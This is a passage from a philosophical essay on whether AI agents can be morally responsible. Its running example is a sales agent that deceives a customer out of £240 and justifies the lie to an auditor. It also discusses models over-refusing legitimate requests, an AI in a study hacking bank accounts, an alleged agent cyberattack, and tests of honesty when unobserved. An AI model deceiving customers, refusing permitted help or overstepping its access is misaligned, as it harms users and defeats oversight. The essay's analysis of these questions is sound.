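For Taylor, a responsible agent must be able to judge its desires as noble or base. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) argues that AI systems can't do this. A soldier who refuses to run is partly deciding what kind of person to be, but a model's choice doesn't change the model, because its parameters stay the same. Dai adds, following Taylor, that a machine's purposes belong to its users. A computer is calculating the payroll only because someone is using it for that. If another user needed the same calculation to find the digits of pi, the computer would be calculating pi.

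The payroll example doesn't fit the sales agent well. No user could make it true that the agent was calculating pi when it wrote to Mrs Okafor, and nobody at the company had the purpose of deceiving her. An agent's choices can also now change it. If it can keep notes, it can decide today to stop mentioning repair bills and act on that decision next week, even though the underlying model is the same.

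Dai considers whether Anthropic's constitutional training might approximate strong evaluation, because a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. Dai objects that people wrote the principles, but people also learn words like "cowardly" from others. A better objection is that the model judges its answers, whereas Taylor's soldier judges his desire to run. It is easy to get a language model to write that lying to a customer is shabby. Taylor thought that describing a desire in such terms can change the desire. Someone would still have to show that this happens in a model.

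No one seems to have shown yet that artificial agents can evaluate their own values. In 2025 Ward knew of no attempt to test whether AI systems can step back from their goals and change them. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, conclude that current systems can't critically revise their values. They compare these systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because others imposed the systems' values through training. This makes the systems sound a lot like JoJo. But Formosa and colleagues infer the inability largely from how the systems work. The experiments on self-knowledge and stability don't test it, since they measure whether a model can describe its tendencies and keep them, not whether it can find fault with them.

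### An experiment with the sales agent

To test whether its agent really endorses selling by any means, the company could let it choose between two updates, one of which would make it less willing to lie, and then install the one it chose. If the agent chose the same update however the company described them, that would be much better evidence of a second-order volition than its remark to the auditor.

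Testing whether the agent can evaluate its desires would take longer. The company could let it read a month of its own conversations and the complaints from customers who later found their guarantees, then write itself notes about how to work in future. The auditor would then leave, and nobody would tell the agent to be honest. Yoshizawa and Kanai propose checking whether an agent keeps its commitments when no current instruction tells it to and it loses something by doing so, which here would be sales, and whether it revises those commitments in response to reasons.

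The experiment would need a control, because developers often train models to please people. A second copy of the agent could read a bad argument instead, such as a memo claiming that telling customers about their guarantees is disloyal. If bad arguments changed the agent's behaviour as easily as good ones, the agent would be agreeable rather than reflective.

Even an agent that ignored the memo and changed its ways after reading the complaints might have concluded only that lies about guarantees are bad for business because customers can check them, and switched to lies they can't check. It would then be revising its behavior to serve its deepest goal, much like JoJo training himself not to flinch at executions. Wolf also requires that the agent be able to see that lying to Mrs Okafor would have been wrong even if she had never found out.

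## Can artificial agents tell right from wrong?

If you show a current language model the sales agent's conversation with Mrs Okafor and ask whether the lie was wrong, it will almost certainly say yes. Wolf's first ability, telling right from wrong, requires more. The model should also be able to give the right reason, which is roughly that Mrs Okafor trusted the agent and lost £240 as a result. If the company then used the model to sell repair plans, it should act on that reason by telling customers about their guarantees. And it should understand the reason, not just repeat what people tend to write about lying.

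A person can do some of these things without the others. Huckleberry Finn acts for the right reasons while believing that he is doing wrong, and a swindler may be able to explain exactly what is wrong with swindling and still swindle. So even if a model gives good verdicts and good reasons for them, that doesn't settle whether it has the ability Wolf had in mind.

### Verdicts

Models' moral verdicts match people's fairly well when people agree with one another. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the two on real dilemmas and reports that the match gets worse when people are divided. The models also relied on a narrower range of values than people did.

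Readers often can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote a moral argument. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for various choices, written by people and language models. They identified the source more often than chance, but less than 75 per cent of the time. Overall, they did not prefer the human justifications, and in especially hard cases they preferred those by the models. But they were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed a machine had written it.

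Other research has found biases in models' moral advice. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared their answers with those of American participants. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than the participants did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. A model with this bias might, for example, answer "no" both when asked whether to keep a promise and when asked whether to break it. Both tendencies probably came from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Newer models give more consistent answers in the 2026 tests described below, but those tests don't measure the bias towards "no", so it may remain.

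Even perfect agreement with people's moral judgments would be a poor test of the ability Wolf describes. A model trained only on what white Virginians wrote in 1855 would probably match their verdicts on slavery closely. To test whether it could tell right from wrong, we would have to ask whether it could use what it had read about, say, mothers and children to see what was wrong with slavery.

### Competence or imitation

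In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, try to describe better tests. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for the reasons that make them acceptable. They describe three difficulties in testing for competence.

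One difficulty in testing whether a model can tell right from wrong is what some researchers call the *facsimile problem*. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, and ordinary tests can't reveal the difference, because the model was probably trained on the test questions and on what experts wrote about them. The remedy is to ask questions nobody has discussed before. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, interviewed one of these researchers, the philosopher Joshua May, and mentions an example involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

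Another difficulty is that what matters morally depends on the context. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A good test should vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that the model responds only to the relevant ones. Researchers found that some models responded even to the format of a question, giving opposite answers depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a short reply.

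The last difficulty is that moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life, so there may be no single set of correct answers for a system that people use all over the world.

May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. He is right that people give models too much credit for fluency. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. But imitation can lead to competence. Children learn to talk about fairness by copying adults, and we stop calling it copying when they can apply the idea to a quarrel that no adult has described to them. If a model can do this too, the facsimile problem becomes less serious. Someone could still insist that the model doesn't *really* understand, but would then have to say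 what understanding involves beyond such abilities. Véliz (discussed later in this section) thinks it involves feeling.

### Giving the right reasons

The philosopher Seth Lazar leads a group that has tested models on moral reasons as well as verdicts. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar distinguishes *analytical* competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, from *practical* competence, which is being disposed to act on them. Most of the group's work is on analytical competence.

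In the first, small test in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), people and AI models read twelve short cases. For each case, they wrote down which features mattered morally, what reasons those features gave for acting, how the reasons fitted together and what to do. Judges who didn't know who wrote each answer rated the models' answers at least as highly as the human ones. When the researchers added a lot of irrelevant detail to the same cases, the models tended to do worse relative to people.

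In a much larger follow-up, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), the group generated 1,000 cases set in contexts from personal relationships to public institutions. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of each case. They then added distractions, such as an emotional story before the case, pointless details within it or an unrelated conversation, and asked again. A separate program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1.

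The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with averages of 0.57 to 0.69 when the researchers paired a model's lists for two unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed but had little effect on what the list was about. A tiny model from 2024 did much worse. In several conditions, its two lists for the same case were no more alike than lists for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failure.

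The comparison with unrelated cases largely rules out a problem that Kilov and colleagues raise, that a model could score well by giving the same bland list every time. Such a model's lists would have been about as similar for unrelated cases as for related ones. A better worry is that two lists about the same nurse and the same patient will resemble each other even if neither picks out what matters. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that the original lists were good.

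The models were also told to look for moral features, whereas nobody told the sales agent that its conversation with Mrs Okafor raised a moral question. Lazar similarly argues that in written cases generally, anyone who has reduced a real situation to a few hundred words has already picked out most of what matters. The group has begun to use video instead and has labelled 190 clips by hand, but doesn't yet have a human baseline to compare the models with.

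Lazar's group also disputes a more pessimistic result. Chiu and colleagues collected 1,000 moral cases for *MoReBench* (2025) and had philosophers write detailed marking criteria for each. The best models' answers scored about 60 to 70 per cent. Lazar objects that these scores are hard to interpret because no human took the same test. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), the group gave models the philosophers' instructions and asked them to write the criteria themselves. The models scored up to 89 per cent by *MoReBench*'s own scoring. The models' original answers also scored better when the researchers removed ambiguities from the philosophers' criteria.

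Writing a marking scheme differs from answering the question, since a student told to include everything relevant might write an excellent scheme but leave half of it out of her essay. The scheme would still show that she knew the material, so the result suggests that the models failed to use knowledge they had. Lazar concludes that the problem of reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable". This seems fair, and it is compatible with much of what May says, because May wants to know whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produce its answer.

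### Acting on reasons

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower way that would hurt nobody. He needs to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the quick way, and let that reason affect which way he goes. He must also be able to choose differently if the facts change, as when the bystander leaves. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, noticing the bystander and counting the injury as a reason belong to receptivity, and letting the reason affect what he does is reactivity.

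Fischer and Ravizza could only imagine what a person would have done if the reasons had been different. Researchers can find out what a model would do by rerunning the same conversation with one fact changed. They could tell the sales agent that £240 is Mrs Okafor's heating money for the winter, or that an auditor will read the conversation. If it stopped lying only when told about the auditor, it would resemble the version of Nadia who leaves the money in the till only when a police officer is standing next to her.

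Lazar describes a study, carried out with Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali, of rules that don't deserve obedience because they are unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose them. The three wrote requests for help in getting round such rules, basing them on real requests from online forums and making sure that helping would harm nobody. They also wrote requests that a model ought to refuse. A model that responds to the relevant reasons should refuse the second group far more often than the first.

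OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate, while xAI's Grok helped with both, including many requests that were obviously harmful. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished between the two better, but also refused some people they should have helped. Lazar attributes these failures to how developers train the models, not to an inability to see that a rule is bad. If so, the GPT models were receptive to these reasons but not reactive to them, meaning that they recognised a rule was bad and applied it anyway. To confirm this, we would need to know whether a model that refuses has recognised what is wrong with the rule.

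Another of the group's studies tests whether a model's choices follow the strength of a reason. Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury took outcomes that can be better or worse by degrees and wrote seven versions of each. One set might range from saving one person to saving a thousand. The models put the versions in the expected order about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then had the models choose 20 times between each version and an unrelated outcome. A model that ranks saving ten people above saving five should choose saving ten over a third option at least as often as it chooses saving five over that option.

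The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence on this test, compared with 10 per cent for a model that had only learned to predict text. Some of the remaining failures may be due to chance, since each comparison involved only 20 choices. But if a model ranks saving ten above saving five, yet picks saving five more often when each is paired with the same alternative, it doesn't respond to reasons in the intelligible pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require. Lazar reports that models were more coherent about subjects close to those their developers train them on. This is worrying because an agent in use will often meet situations its developers did not foresee.

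Current models are good at recognising moral reasons in writing, and some evidence suggests these reasons affect what they do, though how much depends on the developer. Sekatskaya argues that current reasoning models show weak reasons-responsiveness. That is plausible, but so does an agoraphobe who would leave the house only in a fire. Brink and Nelkin require moderate reasons-responsiveness, so a model would have to act on moral reasons regularly. Most of the evidence, however, comes from models describing, advising or choosing between imaginary outcomes, and Kilov and colleagues say their results can't be extended to competence in practice.

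Arpaly gives Huckleberry Finn credit for helping Jim escape slavery even though Huck believed it was wrong. By the same reasoning, she could hardly give a model credit for condemning deception whenever anyone asked if it then deceived Mrs Okafor.

### Véliz on moral zombies

Even if a model did all this in practice as well as on paper, some philosophers would deny that it could tell right from wrong because it lacks *phenomenal consciousness*, meaning that it has no experiences. If you burn your hand, for example, there is something it is like for you to feel the burn.

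Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, borrows an imaginary creature from the philosophy of mind. A zombie, in this sense, behaves exactly like a person and complains about the cold, but feels nothing. Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent and argues that it could not. She thinks algorithms are in the same position. Her main argument is roughly this:

1. Only an agent that can act for moral reasons is morally responsible.
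2. To act for moral reasons, an agent must understand what it can do to others, including what it means to cause them pain.
3. Only a being that has felt pleasure or pain can understand this.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not morally responsible for anything.

Suppose you tell a zombie that it is hurting your foot and ask it to step off, and it steps off. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to your reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like. She doesn't require people to have felt every kind of pain. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows what other pains are like.

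Véliz also argues that moral motivation depends on feeling. When we think of hurting someone, we remember being hurt, and this makes us hesitate. A being that feels nothing can at most have a list of values with a number next to each. She thinks such a being can't act for moral reasons, because nothing matters to it.

Some of what she says about algorithms is out of date. In 2021 she wrote that a machine can only follow instructions that stand in for moral reasons. For example, a program designed to avoid making people cry would never vaccinate a child. Current models don't have that problem, and they can explain why the child should be vaccinated. But this doesn't affect her third premise, since a zombie could give the same explanation.

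### Semler's reply

Semler considers the capacities that seem most likely to need consciousness and argues that none of them does:

1. A moral agent must be able to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them.
2. Acting intentionally takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and many of these don't feel like anything. You believe that Switzerland is a country even when you aren't thinking about it.
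3. Having a moral concept takes the ability to use it accurately in sophisticated ways.
4. Responding to moral reasons takes the three abilities that Aleks has, and an agent can have these without feeling the pull of a reason.
5. Understanding moral reasons takes the ability to explain them and to apply them to new cases.
6. So a being without consciousness could be a moral agent.

For the fifth step, Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why it was wrong to lie to Mrs Okafor can follow an explanation of why, put it in their own words, and work out from the facts that the lie was wrong. They can do the same in a similar case, such as an agent falsely telling a customer that spare parts for his boiler are no longer available. None of these abilities seems to require feelings.

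Véliz and Semler agree that a moral agent must understand what it does to others. They disagree about Véliz's third premise, that this understanding requires experience. Semler accepts that a being without experience would lack part of the concept of pain, because it wouldn't know how pain feels. But it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing pain is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations and meet them.

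Semler also asks what our own experience of pain contributes to our understanding of wrongs. Someone with depression might reasonably object if another person claimed to understand it because they had been sad. We have no idea what it is like for an octopus to suffer, yet we can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. If having felt some pain doesn't tell us what these other experiences are like, it is hard to see why it should be what allows us to understand wrongs in general.

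### What would an unfeeling agent miss?

Semler admits that the people in these examples have all felt something. Mel knows what a bad feeling is like, and this may be what lets her rely on what other people tell her about the rest. Nobody can test this on humans, because even someone born unable to feel physical pain has been sad or frightened.

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argues that a blind woman can't fully grasp the concept of red, and that a being without moral emotions likewise can't fully grasp the concept of moral wrongness. Semler answers that this standard is too demanding, because the blind woman still has the concept of red. That seems right about red, but pain may be different. The blind woman can know why drivers must stop at a red light, because the reason doesn't depend on how red looks. But the main reason not to burn someone is how it feels to be burned. A being that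 had never felt anything could know that there was a reason not to burn people, and how strong it was, but in a sense it wouldn't know what the reason was.

It is less clear that this matters for responsibility. Semler quotes the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that someone who isn't oppressed can understand oppression because what matters is that people are hurt, and perhaps how much, "rather than what exactly the hurt feels like". A being that knew these things would have everything it needed to avoid hurting people. If responsibility depends on a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing, as Brink and Nelkin think, such a being seems to have had that opportunity.

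Many wrongs also have little to do with pain. Mrs Okafor may never find out that the agent lied about her guarantee, and may enjoy the winter more because she thinks her boiler is insured. The lie was still wrong, because the agent used her trust to take her money. An unfeeling agent could apparently understand that. Véliz might answer that deceiving Mrs Okafor matters only because things matter to her, and that a being to which nothing matters can't understand this. But that is a stronger claim than the one about pain, and the example of the man who can't feel labour pains doesn't support it. The argument about pain might show at most that an unfeeling agent can't be blamed for cruelty, while leaving it open to blame for fraud.

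Véliz's argument about motivation depends on what it takes to value something. Semler replies that an unfeeling agent could still want other people to be well off, and that most philosophers deny that people help others only for the pleasant feelings. Semler's reply is convincing if a desire is a disposition to bring something about. If wanting something requires a disposition to feel pleased about it, Véliz is right, but then an unfeeling agent couldn't want to sell repair plans either.

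Semler claims only to have moved the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary, which seems about right. Semler also doesn't think that existing systems qualify. The thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) argues that they lack mental states and show only minimal levels of the moral competence that moral agency requires. But Semler finished it in January 2025, before any of the evaluations by Lazar's group. If understanding consists of the abilities on Hills's list, it is now harder to deny that the best models have some of it.

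### JoJo, the psychopath and the unfeeling system

The table compares JoJo and the idealised psychopath with the sales agent and an imaginary model that reasons well about morality and acts accordingly. Both artificial systems are assumed to feel nothing.

| | Says that the wrong he or it does is wrong | Can explain why | Acts on the reason | Has felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JoJo | No | No | No | Yes |
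| Idealised psychopath | Yes | Can repeat what others say | Only when it suits him | Yes |
| Sales agent | Not when the auditor asks | Its underlying model probably can | No | No |
| Well-behaved model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The well-behaved model can recognize that a prisoner's pain is a reason not to torture him, whatever feelings it may lack. JoJo can't recognize this, even though he knows from his own life what pain is like.

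An artificial agent might seem closer to the psychopath, who in Levy's view knows only what other people call wrong. Véliz also makes this comparison. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments, but they lack guilt and sympathy, so intelligence evidently isn't enough for moral agency. They feel at least some pain, so feeling pain isn't enough either, and Véliz claims only that it is necessary. She adds that psychopaths who tolerate pain better also tend to be more callous. This fits her view, but the people studied all feel something, so the correlation can't show what a being that felt nothing would be unable to understand.

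The psychopath is alarming because other people's pain doesn't count with him when he decides what to do. If the well-behaved model gives up a sale to tell Mrs Okafor the truth, when nobody is checking and it hasn't been instructed to, then her interests do count in its decision, and it lacks only the feelings that usually accompany this in people. Wolf's definition of sanity requires an agent to "recognize and appreciate" what matters. The model is sane by this definition if appreciating a reason means giving it the right weight for the right reason, but not if appreciation has to include feeling. It is unclear from Wolf's argument which meaning she needs. She introduced the sanity condition to explain why JoJo can't correct his values, but the model could apparently correct its own.

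The sales agent is harder to classify. It told the auditor that the lie was fine, as JoJo would have done, but JoJo has never been able to say what is wrong with torture, whereas the agent's underlying model could write a newspaper column condemning what the agent did. The agent therefore seems more like the head teacher who is fair at school but not at home, and the auditor could test it in a similar way, by showing it the column and asking it to compare the column with its own conversations. If it then began telling customers about their guarantees and kept doing so after the auditor had gone, it probably had the ability all along and wasn't using it. If it could explain every sentence of the column and still went on lying, that would be some evidence that it had the psychopath's incapacity, although it might instead understand that lying is wrong and do it anyway, as an ordinary thief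 does with stealing.

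## Who can be blamed when an artificial agent does wrong

Suppose further tests convince the auditor that the sales agent can't see what was wrong with lying to Mrs Okafor. On Wolf's view, the agent is then no more to blame for the lie than JoJo is for torture. Mrs Okafor has still lost £240 to what looks very much like fraud. JoJo's victims can at least blame his father, who wanted a son like himself, but nobody at the company wanted the agent to lie.

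### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would produce many cases with nobody to blame. He started from the idea that people usually assign responsibility for a machine based on who controls it. If you burn your house down with an ordinary candle, you are responsible because you knew what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

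A machine that keeps learning after its sale doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from the traffic in the building how to keep average waiting times short. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The lift isn't defective, since it learns by trial and error and so has to make some errors. But no manual could have told the owner that it would do this. The argument can be set out as follows:

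1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can't predict what it will do in a particular situation, so they don't have enough control.
3. So they are not responsible for what it does.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. He mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. He also assumed step 4, because he was writing about the people involved.

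### What the makers could have known

The second premise is true of particular acts. Nobody at the company could have predicted what the agent would write to Mrs Okafor. But people are often to blame for harms they couldn't predict in detail. A driver who knows that her brakes are worn is to blame when they cause a crash, even though she couldn't have known on which journey it would happen. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee against errors, but control doesn't require a guarantee. The company rewarded its agent only for sales, and anyone who has managed salespeople knows that this can lead them to mislead customers. The company could have penalised false statements during training or read some of the agent's messages.

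Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a dangerous lift without a proper warning, but he calls this a separate point. It seems closer to his main point than he suggests. We can blame the company for the agent's lie because of how it trained the agent, just as we blame a drunk driver for a crash he could no longer prevent.

In some of Matthias's cases, there may be no wrong to blame anyone for. He describes a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it err on the side of false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. A healthy patient who gets a false alarm is harmed, but if the designers made a reasonable choice and explained the program's limits, nobody has wronged him. Similarly, when a technician loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, Matthias holds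 that nobody is responsible and society bears the loss.

A more troubling case is a second company that takes every reasonable precaution. It penalises lies in training, hires independent testers and reads thousands of conversations, but its agent finds a way of misleading customers that no one had thought of. This company is probably not to blame. If its agent can't understand what it did, there is a real responsibility gap, though a much narrower one than Matthias described. The gap also won't last, because the next company should test for the trick once it is known.

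Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that there are responsibility gaps but denies that AI has created a new problem. This seems right if Wolf is right that JoJo is not responsible for his cruelty. A boy who became just as cruel through a series of accidents would not be responsible either, and his victims would have nobody to blame, even though no AI was involved.

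### Jo and the company

One reply to Matthias is that whoever forms an agent's values is responsible for what the agent does with them. This works very well for Jo, who is to blame both for what he did to his son JoJo and for the torture JoJo commits. Jo would still be to blame for the torture if Wolf were wrong and JoJo were fully responsible too. Frankfurt's example of two people who flick separate switches for the same light shows that blame need not be divided into shares. Likewise, the company couldn't reduce its own blame by proving that its agent was a moral agent.

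However, few companies resemble Jo. How much blame they deserve depends on what they intended and what they could have known.

| Who formed the agent's values | What they intended or knew | Are they to blame for what the agent does? |
|---|---|---|
| Jo | Wanted his son to be like him | Yes |
| A company that finds out its agent is lying and keeps using it | Knew about the lies and liked the sales | Yes |
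| The company that sold Mrs Okafor the plan | Didn't know, but could easily have found out | Yes, though less |
| The careful company | Took every reasonable precaution | Probably not |

We should expect more of companies than of parents, because a company can test its agent before any customer uses it and decide not to release it, while parents must still raise a child whose character worries them.

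This reply concerns accountability and answerability. Mrs Okafor can fairly resent the company, demand her money back and ask it to justify training an agent that way.

### Is the system responsible in any sense?

Step 4 of the argument may be true in one sense of "responsible" and false in another. Altehenger and colleagues point out that writers on the gap have meant different things by the word. Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons, mainly asked whether a machine could deserve punishment. Maximilian Kiener asked who has to explain and justify what happened. Altehenger and colleagues argue only that a machine's conduct can be attributable to it, so their argument could close the gap only in that sense. If the agent has the kind of desires they describe, Mrs Okafor might be right to call it ruthless, but that wouldn't help her much, because she still wouldn't have an apology.

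Daniel Tigard, who denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, has defended the view that AI systems can be blameworthy in the answerability sense. According to Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, he also suggests building systems that can explain particular results to their users. Such systems would be useful, but explaining an action is not the same as justifying it. A flight recorder can help explain a crash, but nobody thinks the recorder or the aeroplane is answerable for it. An answerable agent must be able to treat "Why did you do that?" as a challenge to its judgement.

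The sales agent justified its lies to the auditor partly by saying that customers can check the facts for themselves. If this is why it lied, it seems answerable in Angela Smith's sense, like the man who robbed a shop because he wanted a beer. But models are poor at describing their own behaviour, so the agent may have made up the justification when the auditor asked. The auditor could test this by showing the agent that most customers can't check the facts. If the agent accepted this and kept lying to those customers, its justification probably had little to do with why it lied.

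Accountability is harder to establish. We have supposed that the agent can't see what is wrong with lying, so on Wolf's view, and on Brink and Nelkin's, it would be unfair to hold it accountable for lying. If the careful company is the only other party involved, no one is accountable for the lie, even if it is attributable to the agent.

### What blaming a machine could achieve

Altehenger and Menges ask whether blaming AI systems has a point, leaving aside whether the systems are blameworthy. They argue that blame does several valuable things, and that we have some reason to blame AI systems if doing so would still achieve enough of them, though other reasons may outweigh this one.

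Their main example is a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly ahead of pedestrians' safety. A pedestrian who blames the car is protesting, or insisting that his safety matters. He also signals to other people which norms he accepts, and he may start a conversation about how cars ought to behave. None of this requires the car to understand him. Similarly, people still condemn American slaveholders, who are long dead and can't answer, because doing so helps the living see what was wrong with slavery.

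They also use Scanlon's idea that blame changes a relationship. In their adaptation of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, an AI system replaces the butler. It has learned to prioritize planning the staff's work, but begins to neglect this to search the internet for bargains. Its users stop relying on it, much as an employer would take the job away from a careless butler. The table applies their list to Mrs Okafor's case and adds the company for comparison.

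| What blame can do | If she blames the agent | If she blames the company |
|---|---|---|
| Protest against the lie | Yes | Yes |
| Signal that she rejects such lies | Yes | Yes |
| Start a conversation about what was wrong | With other people, and perhaps with the agent | Yes |
| Change a relationship | She stops trusting the agent | She stops buying from the company |
| Improve future behaviour | Only if the agent learns from complaints | Yes, if complaints cost it money |
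| Make the wrongdoer suffer | Probably not | Its staff and owners might |

Altehenger and Menges don't count the last row in favour of blaming anyone, because they deny that a guilty party's suffering is good in itself. In the other rows, blaming the company seems to work at least as well as blaming the agent. They can reply that it's possible to blame both. They also give cases in which only the machine is there to be blamed, such as a robot waiter that serves white customers first while its designers are elsewhere. Telling the robot off in front of everyone shows support for the customers it ignored.

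This is a good reason to say something, but the customers could get the same support from someone who loudly blamed the designers. Like Schlick's theory, the argument could also justify blaming innocent people. Altehenger and Menges answer that blaming the innocent is normally wrong because it harms them unfairly, and blame probably doesn't harm a machine. Blaming the machine would then not be unfair to it, but could still be a mistake, just as it is a mistake to be amused by a joke that isn't funny. They accept that blame is fully appropriate only if its target is blameworthy.

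Blaming the machine might also be unfair to other people. If Mrs Okafor directs her anger at the agent, the managers who never read its messages may escape it. Altehenger and Menges agree that this worry is serious and will sometimes be a reason to blame only the company.

### Sanctions and amends

In the forum discussion *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a commenter objects that language models can't be responsible for anything, because they can't make amends or pay penalties and don't continue to exist as one coherent thing. This objection applies to accountability in particular, since attributability doesn't require any of these things.

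An agent with access to a payment system could make some amends by refunding Mrs Okafor and writing to every other customer it misled, but the money would be the company's. Altehenger and Menges quote Christian List's proposal that AI systems should be backed by assets or insurance, so that they or their legal representatives can pay fines and compensation. This would get victims paid, which matters a great deal, but it wouldn't make the AI systems accountable, since insurance also covers damage that no one is accountable for, such as storm damage.

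The agent can apologise, but it can't feel guilty if it has no feelings. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that this matters even if the system is a moral agent. A machine without consciousness would have no felt emotions and, unlike a person, couldn't be wronged. Semler thinks these differences affect personal relationships and some forms of responsibility, and therefore which decisions we should leave to machines. A system could then have every capacity that moral agency requires and still be unable to feel the remorse that Mrs Okafor might reasonably want from it.

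The commenter's point about continuing to exist depends on what we count as the agent. The same model may hold thousands of conversations at once, and the company may replace it next month. If the company retrains it until it is scrupulously honest, it is hard to say whether the thing that lied to Mrs Okafor still exists. People change too, but a man who reforms normally remembers what he did and can take responsibility for it. Unless the agent has a lasting memory, the company may be the only party to the sale left to answer for the lie.

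### How people divide the blame

Many people are willing to blame machines. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money. The user suggested nothing illegal, but the system hacked into bank accounts. The average blame rating was 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user. Participants also rated the AI as more of a cause (80.4 against 42.2). The story had only these two characters, so participants could not blame the developer.

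*The Double Standard of Ownership* reports a different result. In its 2025 experiments on owners and property that can act for itself, participants never blamed the property more than its owner. Perhaps people expect more of an owner than of someone who merely types a request. The form of the question may also matter. Participants always judged both parties, and the paper suggests that people asked to judge only one might blame whichever one they were asked about.

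Research on self-driving cars is just as mixed. In one study reviewed in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), people blamed an automated driver less when it shared a car with a human driver and both made mistakes. In another, people blamed automated drivers more across all the situations tested.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* describes a 2025 experiment about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. Some participants read a version in which the AI was the grammatical subject, and others read a version of the same events in which it was an instrument. The wording affected how responsible people held the AI and the company. Judgements that shift with the grammar are weak evidence about who is to blame. The effect also gives companies a reason to choose their words carefully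 after an accident.

Jurors' willingness to blame a machine could affect how much a victim receives, because a court can't collect damages from a machine. If jurors gave an AI system 40 per cent of the fault and then had to divide that share among the people involved, they might assign some of it to the victim. In many American states, a victim whose total share came to more than half would receive no damages.

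### What the law says

Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that didn't exist, and the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal replied that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

California has since written a similar principle into law. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC, an American privacy organisation.

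The final text of the law lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or organisations, so it doesn't make companies liable for everything their systems do, as TechNet, an industry group, had warned it might. If Mrs Okafor had lived in California, the company couldn't have escaped liability by saying that the agent acted on its own. It could still have argued that nobody could have foreseen the lie, which is Matthias's second premise. Foreseeability is also at issue in the lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that a July cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, another AI company, was "entirely foreseeable".

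These answers are about legal liability and settle less about moral responsibility than their supporters sometimes imply. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), states that AI systems "are not responsible actors" but tools. The law would make sense even if artificial agents were fully responsible for their actions, since employers are often liable for what their employees do at work even when the employee is entirely to blame.

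The committee also raises an open legal problem with claims such as fraud, which depend on what the defendant intended or knew. The agent had looked up Mrs Okafor's guarantee and told her the opposite of what it found, but nobody at the company knew about the conversation. She could more easily show that the company was careless than that it deceived her, even though her complaint would be about deception.
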